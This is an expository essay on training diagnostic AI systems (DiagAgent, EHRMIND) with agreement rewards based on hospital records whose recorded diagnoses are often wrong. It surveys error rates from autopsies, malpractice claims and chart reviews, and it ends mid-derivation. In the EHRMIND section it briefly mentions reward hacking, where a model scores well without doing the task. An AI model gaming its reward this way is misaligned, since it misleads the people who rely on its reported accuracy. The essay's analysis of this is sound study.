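# Training AI to agree with recorded human decisions that are often wrong: the case of medical diagnosis

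## How a recorded diagnosis becomes a training signal

AI systems that suggest diagnoses learn largely from hospital records. In training, a system receives the facts of a past case, proposes a diagnosis, and gets credit if it matches the one the patient's doctors wrote down. The method is cheap because hospitals already hold millions of such records and nobody has to label the cases again. But doctors make mistakes, and some of those mistakes stay in the record. When a recorded diagnosis is wrong, training rewards the system for repeating the mistake instead of proposing the correct diagnosis.

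### One hospital stay

A man came to a Boston hospital with several hours of abdominal pain. The pain had started around his navel and moved to the lower right of his belly, and he had chills, nausea, diarrhoea and no appetite. His doctors ordered a blood count, which showed a high white cell count, and then a CT scan. The radiologist reported a dilated, fluid-filled appendix with no perforation or abscess. The doctors' final diagnosis was appendicitis. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses his case to illustrate an AI system trained on thousands of hospital stays like his.

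The patient's stay produced time-stamped tests, numerical blood results, the radiologist's free-text report, a discharge note with the diagnosis under its own heading, and, last, billing codes. According to the *diagnoses_icd* documentation page for MIMIC, the public database that holds his record, trained staff read the signed notes and assign these codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) when the patient leaves. Billing conventions also determine the order of the codes. For a patient with sepsis, the infectious agent must come first and sepsis second.

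Some information is lost when coders turn a doctor's note into a code. Suppose a scan is unclear and the doctors write "probable appendicitis". The official US guidelines, quoted in RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, require coders to enter an inpatient diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established. A model trained on the codes therefore cannot tell a certain appendicitis from a doubtful one. Coders also disagree with each other. *A giant with feet of clay* (Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini, 2018) cites a study of research forms in which three professional coders, using the same terminology and instructions, all chose the same core concept only 33% of the time.

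### The patient, the disease and the label

Three symbols keep the parts of the problem separate.

- **x** stands for the patient's features: age, symptoms, history, test results, whatever the model receives as input.
- **y** stands for the true condition, meaning what the patient actually had, whether or not anyone found out.
- **ỹ** stands for the recorded label, the diagnosis in the record, which training treats as the right answer.

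For a single disease, y and ỹ each equal 1 (disease) or 0 (no disease). The man with the abdominal pain has ỹ = 1 for appendicitis. Given his scan, y is very probably 1 too, though a pathologist could tell more reliably by examining the removed appendix under a microscope. Many diagnoses never get such a check.

The true condition, y, is also sometimes an idealisation. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study of elderly people admitted with pneumonia, chronic obstructive lung disease or heart failure, who were regularly treated for two or more of these at once. They add that the "ground truth" in medicine can change with the standard chosen to measure it. We still need y, because without it we could not say that a record is wrong.

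### Two ways to train on the record

In *supervised learning*, the model assigns a probability to each possible label, and training raises the probability of the label in the record. Training minimises −log p(ỹ | x), averaged over patients, where x is the model's input and ỹ is the recorded label. The formula does not include the true condition, y. In *EHRSHOT*, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained a model this way on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code in a patient's timeline from the codes before it. *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD*, a dataset that pairs heart tracings with discharge codes for the same purpose, describes the codes as "clinical ground truth".

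In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an answer ŷ, usually after some written reasoning, and receives a score. The simplest score is an *agreement reward*, which is 1 if ŷ matches the recorded diagnosis ỹ and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to write out the correct reasoning.

Both methods train the model to match the recorded diagnosis ỹ, but they encourage slightly different behaviour. Suppose 70% of patients who look like x have appendicitis in their record. A perfectly trained supervised model gives appendicitis a probability of 70%. Under an agreement reward, a model that answered "appendicitis" 70% of the time would receive an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always answered "appendicitis" would receive 0.70. Reinforcement learning therefore favours always giving the most common recorded answer.

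The usual algorithm for the second method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each case the model generates a group of answers, and each answer j receives a reward r_j. Its *advantage* is its distance from the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

A_j = (r_j − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can go, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Suppose three of twelve answers match the record. The average reward is then 0.25, and the three matching answers have an advantage of about +1.7, while the other nine have about −0.6. If no answer matches, all rewards are equal and the case provides no signal. If the record is wrong and the nine answers name the disease the patient really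 had, the advantages are the same as before, so the update makes the correct answer less likely.

### DiagAgent: agreement on the diagnosis and on the tests

Qiu and colleagues built DiagAgent, a system that starts from a patient's symptoms and history, requests one test at a time, receives each result, and stops when it gives a diagnosis. Its 15,324 training cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from the Boston hospital. A program copied the text under the heading "discharge diagnosis" in each note. When a note listed several conditions, a language model built the case around a single primary one.

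DiagAgent's reward, which GRPO maximises with five attempts per case, has three parts:

R = r_diag + 0.5 × r_exam + r_turn

The first part of the reward, r_diag, is for agreeing with the recorded diagnosis. A second language model decides whether the two diagnoses are the same disease, even if the names differ. The second part, r_exam, compares the tests the agent ordered with a reference list from the record. It is an F1 score, which is twice the number of tests in common divided by the combined length of the two lists. The last part, r_turn, adds 0.1 if the agent finishes within twelve turns.

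r_exam trains the agent to imitate the doctors' choice of tests as well as their diagnosis. In the appendicitis case, the reference list contains a blood count and a CT scan. An agent that ordered a blood count and an ultrasound would match one of the two tests and get an F1 score of 0.5. It would lose 0.25 of the reward even if it then diagnosed appendicitis and ultrasound was the better test for that patient. The reference list is also biased towards the recorded diagnosis, because the language model that compiled it was told to put the tests most informative about that diagnosis first.

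Training also depends on ỹ through simulated test results. An agent will sometimes ask for a test that nobody ran on the real patient, so Qiu and colleagues trained a simulator, DiagGym, on 114,239 records to generate plausible results. The simulator receives the recorded diagnosis as part of its input. If the doctors wrote "appendicitis" for a patient who had something else, the simulated scan will tend to resemble those of other patients recorded as having appendicitis. The agent would then seldom see a result that could expose the mistake. This is an inference from the simulator's design, and how often it matters is unknown.

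The training raised the model's accuracy, measured as agreement with the recorded diagnosis ỹ. On 750 MIMIC-IV cases kept out of training, a model with 14 billion parameters matched ỹ in 34.9% of cases before this training, 47.6% after supervised learning on full cases, and 62.7% after reinforcement learning.

Qiu and colleagues call the final diagnosis ỹ "confirmed", and their instructions to the judging model present it as "the verified correct diagnosis". Physicians reviewed all 2,257 cases in the test benchmark. Each reviewer read the patient's history and the reference sequence of tests, then assessed whether the steps were appropriate and the case plausible. This review gives the labels some support, but a wrong diagnosis can be plausible, and the reviewers worked from the same record as everyone else. The training cases got no comparable review, except for 1,000 that the team selected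 by hand for a warm-up phase. In a separate test on 100 sampled answers, the judging model agreed every time with a majority of physicians on whether a diagnosis matched the label. The matching is therefore reliable, but this test did not check whether the labels were correct.

### EHRMIND: a strict rule applied to a billing-style code

*Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Wu and Sun, 2025) applies reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* to health records. The method comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer against a rule. The paper's recipe, EHRMIND, also uses GRPO, on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

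The word "verifiable" fits one of the tasks well. The model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical score, such as the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score for stroke risk. The answer follows from a published formula and the facts in the note. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's accuracy from 9.7% to 41.3%.

The reward looks the same for diagnosis, but it depends on recorded codes. The labels come from the benchmark of Wornow and colleagues, which contains the coded histories of 6,739 Stanford patients. At 11:59 p.m. on the day a patient leaves hospital, the model must predict whether a first diagnosis of a given disease will follow within 365 days. Lin and colleagues used four diseases: heart attack, high cholesterol and related lipid disorders, high blood pressure, and pancreatic cancer. The benchmark defines high blood pressure as an occurrence of its code or of one of the more specific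 codes below it, so the recorded label ỹ has replaced the true condition y altogether. A patient whose high blood pressure nobody measures counts as not having it, and so does one diagnosed at a clinic whose records never reach Stanford.

Full histories were too long for the model, so Lin and colleagues used only the recorded conditions and procedures as inputs. These inputs are therefore also largely earlier judgements by doctors and coders.

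One version of EHRMIND had a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o each patient's history and the label, and told it to write a chain of reasoning that led to the label without mentioning that it had the answer. They discarded the examples that GPT-4o had rated with low confidence and kept between 304 and 402 per disease. This filter may have removed some wrong labels, but where it missed one, the model trained on a fluent argument for the wrong conclusion.

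This version raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on patients with and without the label) from 54.8% to 80.4% for pancreatic cancer, and from 48.8% to 65.5% for high blood pressure. Lin and colleagues call the labels "ground truth" and report no check of them against the patients' charts. They prefer a fixed rule to a learned reward model partly because a rule is "immune to reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task, but later suggest that with only two possible answers the model may have exploited shallow shortcuts. Even a rule that compares two strings without error rewards a wrong answer when it matches a wrong label. Codes for heart attack, for example, have identified from 36% to 94% of true cases in validation studies, according to the review *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*.

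### When the record and the patient disagree

A *diagnostic error* occurs when the doctors' conclusion differs from the patient's true condition. They miss a disease, or they name one that the patient does not have. A coding error happens afterwards, when the code fails to match what the doctors concluded. The training algorithm receives only ỹ and cannot distinguish the two, so "recording error" will cover any case in which ỹ ≠ y. For a given disease, two rates describe such errors:

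- the missed-diagnosis rate, ρ₊ = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1), is the share of patients with the disease whose record does not list it;
- the false-diagnosis rate, ρ₋ = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0), is the share of patients without the disease whose record does list it.

A *random error* is a recording error whose probability depends only on the patient's true condition: P(ỹ | y, x) = P(ỹ | y). Typing mistakes come close to this. The error rate can differ between patients with and without a disease. For example, doctors might miss the disease in 30% of patients who have it and wrongly diagnose it in 1% of those who don't. These errors are random if the 30% rate applies to every patient with the disease and the 1% rate to every patient without it, whatever their age or symptoms.

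A *systematic error* is more likely for patients with certain recognisable features. For example, appendicitis pain does not always move to the lower right of the abdomen. If doctors more often record "gastroenteritis" and send patients home when the pain stays around the navel, then ρ₊ is higher for those patients, and the model can identify them because x includes the site of the pain. Cabitza and colleagues give several reasons to expect systematic errors. Doctors may look harder for findings that support their first hypothesis, patients may hide or play down stigmatised symptoms, and people who record blood pressure under an incentive scheme may have a financial interest in the reading. Real records will contain both random and systematic errors, and the labels do not distinguish between them.

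Suppose a hospital's records give the wrong diagnosis for one patient in ten. Can a model trained on them be right about at most nine patients in ten, or can it become more accurate than the doctors who supplied its labels? Whatever accuracy it reaches, do the errors in the records lead it to misdiagnose the same patients the doctors did?

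## How often recorded diagnoses are wrong: autopsies, malpractice claims and second reviews

Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues note in *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms for major vascular events* (2020) that the most quoted figure, that 10–15% of diagnoses are wrong, rests on expert opinion. Measured rates vary widely. Reviewers found errors in 0.4% of 7,926 hospital records and in 2.4% of 1,957 primary-care records. Researchers who used standardised patients, people trained to act out a scripted illness, found errors in 13% of 348 primary-care visits.

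Much of the variation in error rates comes from counting different things. Of 1,152 patients with a blood clot in a vein, 19.9% waited more than a week for the diagnosis and 4.9% more than three weeks, so the error rate depends on how long a delay must be before it counts as an error. Part of the delay came from patients waiting to see a doctor. The choice of denominator changes the rate even more. For spinal abscess, a pocket of infection beside the spinal cord, the same number of serious harms from missed diagnoses equals 61% of misdiagnosed abscesses, 34% of all abscesses, or 0.0005% of all healthcare visits.

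For training, it matters how often the recorded label, ỹ, differs from the true condition, y, and in which direction. None of the studies below measured this for a whole hospital. Autopsy studies come closest, but they cover only patients who died. Malpractice claims and second reviews mostly measure other things, so their results need some conversion before they can be used to estimate label errors.

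### Autopsies

In an autopsy, a pathologist examines the body and compares the findings with the diagnosis the doctors made in life. This is about as near to y as medicine gets. Pathologists usually grade disagreements by the Goldman criteria, which run as follows in *Usefulness of Pathological Autopsy for Patients With Malignant Tumors*:

- **Class I:** a missed major diagnosis that would have changed treatment and might have affected survival.
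- **Class II:** a missed major diagnosis that would not have changed treatment or survival.
- **Class III:** a missed minor diagnosis related to the final illness but not to the cause of death.
- **Class IV:** any other missed minor diagnosis.

Many studies add a class V for full agreement. "Major error" means class I or II.

*Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026) lists 51 major errors from one South African hospital. In one case, the doctors had recorded diabetic ketoacidosis, but the pathologist found bacterial meningitis. This error was class I because doctors can treat meningitis. In another case, a class II error, the doctors had recorded a pulmonary embolus (a clot in the lung), but the pathologist found pancreatic cancer.

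The classes grade a mistake by its consequences, but those don't affect whether a training label is correct. A record that lists an embolus instead of a cancer is wrong whether or not anyone could have saved the patient. It also contains two errors, because it lists a disease the patient did not have and omits one the patient did have. In six of the 51 cases, the doctors had recorded only an embolus and the pathologist named something else. In two others, the pathologist found an embolus that the doctors had not recorded.

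The most influential estimate of how common such errors are comes from a 2003 meta-analysis by Shojania and colleagues, which *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* singles out as a powerful paper. The meta-analysis covered 53 autopsy series spanning 40 years. In the median series, 23.5% of autopsies revealed a major error and 9.0% a class I error. Across the series, rates ranged from 4.1% to 49.8% for major errors and from zero to 20.7% for class I errors.

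These error rates cover only deaths that somebody chose to examine. American hospitals autopsy only about 5% of deaths, and if doctors request autopsies mainly when a case has puzzled them, the examined deaths will contain more errors than the rest. Shojania and colleagues therefore used a regression to adjust for each series' autopsy rate, country and mix of patients. After this adjustment, the rate of major errors fell by a relative 19.4% per decade and the rate of class I errors by 33.4%. A major error rate of 10% would therefore drop to about 8.1% in ten years.

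The regression also gave estimates for an American hospital of the time, which would find major errors in 24.4% of autopsies if it examined 5% of its deaths and in 8.4% if it examined all of them. About half of the 8.4% would be class I errors. The 8.4% figure is the better guide to hospital deaths in general, but it is an extrapolation, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 13.1%.

In the supplement to *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA*, Newman-Toker (2023) treats the whole 8.4% as deaths due to misdiagnosis, or about 82,000 a year in American hospitals. That looks too high, because the supplement describes class II errors as ones that would have changed the patient's care, while the Goldman criteria define them as ones that would not. Class I errors alone give about 40,000 deaths a year. Both classes are still wrong diagnoses, though, so 8.4% is the figure to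 use for counting wrong labels.

It is uncertain how far this applies to living patients. People who die in hospital are sicker than most, often with several diseases at once, so they are probably harder to diagnose correctly. That would make 8.4% too high for an ordinary set of records. An autopsy also tests only the diagnosis at the time of death. In the supplement's example, a clinic diagnoses a patient's sudden headache as migraine and sends the patient home. A week later the patient arrives at an emergency department in a coma, and doctors promptly find a burst aneurysm. If the patient dies, the autopsy confirms the aneurysm and the study counts no error, although the clinic's record is wrong.

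Diagnostic errors seem to be more common in intensive care than average, though the gap may be smaller than a published comparison suggests. *Diagnostic errors in the intensive care unit* (Winters, Custer and Galvagno, 2012) combined 31 autopsy studies and found class I errors in 8% of patients, mostly missed infections and vascular events such as strokes, clots and heart attacks. A summary of the review compares this with the 4.1% for all patients in the earlier meta-analysis. But 4.1% is the projection for a hospital that autopsies every death, and the unadjusted median in the same meta-analysis was 9.0%.

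Newer studies give higher figures, but their samples are small and unusual. Khaba and colleagues report a major error rate of 19.1%, or 51 cases out of all 267 autopsies at the hospital from 2013 to 2018. They excluded autopsies with incomplete records from the analysis but counted them in the denominator, so the true rate could be higher. *Usefulness of Pathological Autopsy* cites rates of 16.6% to 59% in cancer patients. *Post-surgical Autopsy Findings*, a 2025 review of deaths after surgery, gives 21% to 47% for disagreements of every class and finds no clear trend over time. Falling autopsy rates could hide an improvement, because they tend to raise the observed error rate.

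Almost all of this work counts diagnoses that doctors missed. Only one of these studies also allows a calculation of how often they recorded a disease that was not there. Martins, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicopathological diagnostic concordance among autopsied adults living with HIV*, compared records and autopsies for 101 patients at a tropical-disease hospital in Manaus, Brazil. Class I errors occurred in nearly half. Martins and colleagues also report, disease by disease, how often the doctors and the pathologists named it as the underlying cause of death, and how often they agreed. Those counts give both error rates:

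| Disease | Found at autopsy | Recorded by doctors | Both | Missed-diagnosis rate ρ₊ | False-diagnosis rate ρ₋ | Share of recorded cases that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 16 | 31 | 13 | 19% | 21% | 58% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 16 | 20 | 8 | 50% | 14% | 60% |
| Histoplasmosis | 11 | 3 | 3 | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Pneumocystosis | 10 | 3 | 1 | 90% | 2% | 67% |

The doctors recorded tuberculosis about twice as often as the pathologists found it, and they missed most cases of two fungal infections, histoplasmosis and pneumocystosis. Martins and colleagues think limited access to specific tests may partly explain this. The rates are rough because each is based on a handful of patients and the 101 autopsies cover only a small share of the 1,318 deaths. Also, some patients counted as wrongly diagnosed with tuberculosis may have had it but died of something else. Even so,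 the table shows that the same set of records can overstate one disease and nearly omit another.

### Malpractice claims

When a missed diagnosis seriously harms a patient, the patient or family may sue, and the insurer's file will contain the medical record, expert opinions and usually the correct diagnosis. *Serious misdiagnosis-related harms in malpractice claims* (Newman-Toker, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) used the insurer CRICO's database, which covers 28.7% of American claims from 2006 to 2015. Specialist coders, typically experienced nurses, had read each file and recorded what went wrong. Of 55,377 closed cases, 11,592 involved a diagnostic error, and 7,379 of those ended in death or serious permanent injury. Vascular events, infections and cancers accounted for 74.1% of the serious cases.

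These numbers show which diseases do the most damage when doctors miss them, but they don't measure how often that happens, because the database contains no patients who were diagnosed correctly and went home, and very few of those who were harmed. Newman-Toker's supplement cites the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which only 1.5% of injuries caused by negligence led to a claim.

People who sue over diagnostic errors are not typical of those affected by them. Nearly two-thirds of the diagnostic cases in the CRICO data involved serious harm, compared with a little under a third of the errors (374 of 1,216) in five clinical studies that the same team later used. Claims also misrepresent how often doctors miss each disease. Strokes and heart attacks are about equally common, and doctors miss strokes roughly ten times as often, yet missed strokes produce only about one and a half times as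 many claims. Newman-Toker suggests that doctors may face a higher legal standard of accuracy when diagnosing heart attacks.

A malpractice claim does not prove that anyone made a mistake, either. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The doctors judged whether there had been an error in 414 claims about a missed or delayed diagnosis that involved an injury, and found none in 155 of them (37%).

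Another doctor might have sorted these claims differently. A second reviewer re-examined a tenth of the files without seeing the first verdict, and Studdert and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.80 for surgical claims and 0.42 for diagnostic claims. The reviewers also knew which claims had ended in payment. Studdert and colleagues expected this to inflate the share of claims judged free of error, because reviewers might unconsciously side with the outcome and 44% of claims had gone unpaid.

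The share of claims found valid was lower at one Dutch insurer, which covers 85% of the country's general practices. *Identifying and prioritizing educational content from a malpractice claims database* (van Sassen, van den Berg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the insurer accepted 138 (16.5%) of the 835 diagnostic claims against general practitioners from 2012 to 2017. The insurer must pay for every claim it accepts, so it is not a neutral judge, and some of the other claims may also have involved errors.

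Studdert's reviewers asked whether a medical error had caused the injury, which is also different from asking whether the label was wrong. A careful doctor can miss a disease that looks like something else without making an error in that sense, but the label will still be wrong. *Medical Malpractice in Wuhan, China* (He, Li and colleagues, 2015) examined 190 claims of all kinds in which the patient had died and had an autopsy. The doctors' diagnosis was correct in 94, wrong in 68 and impossible to classify in 28. Some of the families with a correct diagnosis still had good grounds to complain, for instance about a drug reaction. Doctors had correctly diagnosed only one of the 17 patients who died of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

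### How Newman-Toker and colleagues reached 795,000 serious harms a year

In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) used malpractice claims to choose 15 dangerous diseases and to judge how severe the harm from each tends to be. Claims cannot supply error rates, so the researchers took those from 47 clinical studies of patients known to have one of these diseases, looking at what share had been diagnosed late or not at all.

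For stroke, for example, the calculation starts with hospital discharge data, which gave 952,000 strokes a year. In the clinical studies, doctors initially missed 17.5% of strokes, so about 166,000 missed or delayed diagnoses are expected each year. An estimated 9.8% of all stroke patients die or become permanently disabled because of such an error, which gives about 94,000 serious harms a year.

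Newman-Toker and colleagues repeated this for the other 14 diseases, estimated the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers from category averages, and arrived at 603,000 serious harms. In clinical studies these three categories account for 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis, so they divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000 serious harms, including 371,000 deaths. Their plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000. When they counted only the main diagnosis of each hospital stay instead of the first two, the total fell to 549,000.

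The number of harms made headlines, but the error rates behind it are more useful here:

| Disease | Missed or delayed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5% | 1.0–2.2% |
| Pneumonia | 9.5% | 2.3–14.3% |
| Sepsis | 9.9% | 2.8–20.6% |
| Stroke | 17.5% | 9.5–27.3% |
| Lung cancer | 22.5% | 11.3–37.8% |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 35.6% | 21.0–51.7% |
| Spinal abscess | 62.1% | 54.6–69.2% |

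The average over all the dangerous diseases was 11.1%, but the rate for any one disease can be far from that. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order an electrocardiogram and a blood test within minutes, while a spinal abscess is rare and may begin as back pain. Appendicitis, the diagnosis of the Boston patient in the previous section, is not on the list of 15, and the supplement gives its initial miss rate as no more than about 5%.

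The rates are less certain than they look in a table. In 2020 the same team put the rate for stroke at 8.7%, based on 23 studies with 10,536 patients. Three years later, after a new systematic review, the estimate was twice as high, and the old value lay outside the new confidence interval. The rate also varies greatly among stroke patients, with 24% to 60% of strokes missed when symptoms were mild, vague or temporary.

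### Second reviews of the chart

In a second review, which doesn't require a death or a lawsuit, other doctors read the patient's record afterwards and decide whether the diagnosis was right and came in time. Auerbach and colleagues reviewed the records of 2,428 adults at 29 academic medical centres who had died in hospital or been moved to intensive care in 2019. They found a diagnostic error in 23% of these patients (confidence interval 20.9% to 25.3%), according to Healio's *Harmful diagnostic errors common among hospitalized patients* (2024). Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) reports that 550 patients had an error and 436 of them suffered temporary or permanent harm.

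Auerbach and colleagues chose patients whose hospital stay had gone badly, and a missed diagnosis is one reason a stay goes badly. News reports of the study are easy to misread as saying that hospitals misdiagnose a quarter of all their patients. In a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, a member of the team pointed out that the study does not measure how often diagnostic errors occur in hospital overall.

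Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, studied a more ordinary group, adults admitted to the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They reviewed records in random order until they had found at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error. After 347 records, they had found 52, or 15% (confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). Errors were more common in patients with several diseases (20.9%) than in the others (8.8%).

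The 15% depends heavily on how reviewers settle their disagreements. Two internists read every record independently and agreed on 299 of the 347, or 86%. Because most patients had no error, two reviewers who guessed "no error" nearly every time would also agree often. The reported κ was 0.43, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 76%. A different statistic, less sensitive to rare outcomes, was 0.84. Both reviewers initially found an error in only 18 patients, or 5%. After discussion, with senior colleagues where necessary, 32 of the 48 disputed cases were also classed as errors, so most of the errors in the final count had initially been identified by only one reviewer.

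Some studies do not measure how often reviewers disagree. In *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, a study of suspected COVID-19 cases by the same research group as Auerbach's, two reviewers examined each chart together and recorded one verdict, calling in a third expert if they could not agree. Discussion may well improve the verdict, but readers cannot tell how often two doctors working separately would have reached it.

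Hindsight probably inflates the error counts. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a lung clot will notice the fast pulse on the first day, which at the time was one odd finding among many. The effect may be stronger when the patient has died. *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit* lists as a limitation that its reviewers knew every patient had died, which may have led them to find more errors. The two reviewers agreed very closely, but according to the paper, this knowledge could have biased both in the same direction.

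Chart review also misses some errors, because a reviewer can't detect them if nobody examined the patient properly or wrote down a symptom. This may be one reason why some chart reviews found error rates below 3% while the study with standardised patients found 13%. In that study the researchers knew the correct diagnosis before the visit began, so neither hindsight nor an incomplete record could affect the result.

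Error rates are better known for X-rays, because a second reader can look at the same image. In the 2020 review by Newman-Toker and colleagues, radiologists' error rate is about 30% on films with an abnormal finding but only 3.5–4% in everyday practice. Both figures can be right because most everyday films are normal. If one film in eight were abnormal, and radiologists erred on 30% of those and never on the others, they would err on 3.75% of all films. A hospital could then truthfully report 96% accuracy even though its radiologists missed nearly a third of the abnormal films.

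### Late diagnoses and final labels

Most of these studies count a late diagnosis as an error. Marx and colleagues define an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis, and the cases they describe in detail are all delays. In one, a patient came in after two weeks of mental decline, and the team decided against a new brain scan. The next morning the patient had episodes of freezing and twitching. Over the following days the doctors repeated the scan and managed a lumbar puncture, but neither explained the symptoms. Then an electroencephalogram showed signs of epilepsy, and the patient improved rapidly on medication. The reviewers rated the harm as moderate. But the doctors diagnosed epilepsy before the patient left, so a label taken from the discharge note would probably be correct.

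The same caution applies to the 17.5% for stroke. Newman-Toker and colleagues counted strokes from hospital discharge codes, assuming that a patient whom doctors first sent home would eventually be admitted with the right diagnosis. The 17.5% is therefore the share of eventually recorded strokes that doctors missed at first, and it leaves out strokes that nobody ever recognised.

Whether a delayed diagnosis produces a wrong label depends on which record the label comes from. Suppose a patient goes to an emergency department with dizziness, is sent home with a diagnosis of a harmless inner-ear problem, and returns three days later with an obvious stroke. A model trained on emergency visits gets a wrong label for the first visit, while one trained on discharge diagnoses, as DiagAgent was, gets a correct label from the hospital stay. The labels in the benchmark behind EHRMIND record whether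 a diagnosis follows within a year, so for a disease on its list, a delay of three days would not make the label wrong, but a delay of thirteen months would.

A delay can affect training even when the final label is right, because DiagAgent's reward also depends on the doctors' tests. In the epilepsy case, an agent that went straight to the electroencephalogram could lose reward for skipping the repeat scan and the lumbar puncture.

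So the published rates of missed or delayed diagnosis are probably too high as estimates of ρ₊ in discharge records, at least for diseases that become obvious within days. For a disease that can stay hidden, they could be too low, because neither chart review nor discharge codes will reveal a case that no doctor suspected. Coding mistakes add further error in either direction.

### From an error rate to wrong labels

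Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a certain disease. Doctors miss the disease in 17.5% of the patients who have it, which is the miss rate for stroke, and these misses are never corrected in the records. They also wrongly diagnose it in 2% of the patients who do not have it. The 10% prevalence and the 2% false-diagnosis rate are illustrative assumptions.

| | Recorded as having it | Recorded as not having it | Total |
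|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 82.5 | 17.5 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 100.5 | 899.5 | 1,000 |

Of the 100.5 patients recorded as having the disease, 18 do not have it, so about 18% of the positive labels are wrong, compared with 1.9% of the negative ones. The record still looks very accurate, because only 3.6% of all labels are wrong (17.5 + 18 = 35.5) and the number of recorded cases is almost exactly right.

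In general, if π is the share of patients who have the disease, the share of positive labels that are wrong is

P(y = 0 | ỹ = 1) = (1 − π)ρ₋ / [(1 − π)ρ₋ + π(1 − ρ₊)]

and the share of negative labels that are wrong is

P(y = 1 | ỹ = 0) = πρ₊ / [πρ₊ + (1 − π)(1 − ρ₋)].

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumptions | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Wrong among positives | Wrong among negatives |
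|---|---|---|---|
| As above (π = 10%, ρ₊ = 17.5%, ρ₋ = 2%) | 35.5 | 17.9% | 1.9% |
| Doctors correct most misses before discharge (ρ₊ = 5%) | 23.0 | 15.9% | 0.6% |
| Fewer false diagnoses (ρ₋ = 0.2%) | 19.3 | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Rarer disease (π = 1%) | 21.6 | 70.6% | 0.2% |

Cutting the missed-diagnosis rate from 17.5% to 5% hardly makes the positive labels more reliable. Their reliability depends mostly on the false-diagnosis rate, the share of patients without the disease who are diagnosed with it. There are so many of these patients that even a small error rate produces many wrong positives. For a disease that affects one patient in a hundred, a false-diagnosis rate of 2% would make most of the positive labels wrong. The actual rate is probably lower for rare diseases, since doctors do not often diagnose them without a reason.

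ρ₋ is the rate researchers have measured least. Newman-Toker and colleagues left false diagnoses out of their estimates. They explained in 2020 that a discharge database lists people with a stroke, but to find out how often doctors wrongly diagnose one, researchers would also need to know who came in with similar symptoms but had no stroke, and what happened to them. The Manaus autopsies give a value of 21% for tuberculosis, but in a hospital where the disease was common and the patients were dying.

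The calculation changes again when each patient has a single label, as in DiagAgent's training cases. The relevant error rate is then the share of patients whose main diagnosis is wrong, whatever the disease. The nearest published figure is the 8.4% of hospital deaths with a major error. It dates from about 2002 and doesn't cover patients who went home alive, who make up most of the records in any hospital.

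## Random errors: why a model can become more accurate than the doctors it learned from

Suppose 100 patients come to hospital with the same symptoms and test results, and all of them have appendicitis. Their doctors write "appendicitis" for 80 and, through haste or a clerical error, "gastroenteritis" for the other 20. Nothing in the patients' features separates the two groups, so a model can't learn which patients were mislabelled. If it is rewarded for agreeing with the doctors' records, it gets the most reward by answering "appendicitis" every time. That answer matches only 80 records but is correct for all 100 patients, so the model is more accurate than the doctors it learned from.

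### Why the commonest recorded answer wins

Under an agreement reward, the average reward for giving answer a to patients with features x is the share of such patients whose record lists a:

E[reward | x, a] = P(ỹ = a | x)

If a model varies its answers for similar patients, its expected score is a weighted average of these shares. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no policy scores higher than always giving the most common recorded diagnosis. The model can therefore be more accurate than the record wherever the correct diagnosis is the most common one recorded for similar patients.

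When there are many possible diagnoses, the correct one can be the most common in the records without being the majority. If doctors choose among ten diagnoses, record the correct one for 40% of patients and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, each wrong diagnosis gets less than 7% of the records. The policy that agrees with the records most often is then right every time, although 60% of the records are wrong. Real mistakes are spread less evenly, because doctors mostly confuse a disease with the few others that resemble it.

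### Unequal error rates move the threshold

In the appendicitis example the features settled the diagnosis, but usually they leave some doubt. Let η(x) be the true probability of disease for patients with features x, and η̃(x) the probability that their record lists the disease. A recorded positive can arise in two ways. Either the patient has the disease and the doctors find it, or the patient does not have it and the doctors record it anyway. Adding the two probabilities gives

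η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊)η(x) + ρ₋(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x) + ρ₋

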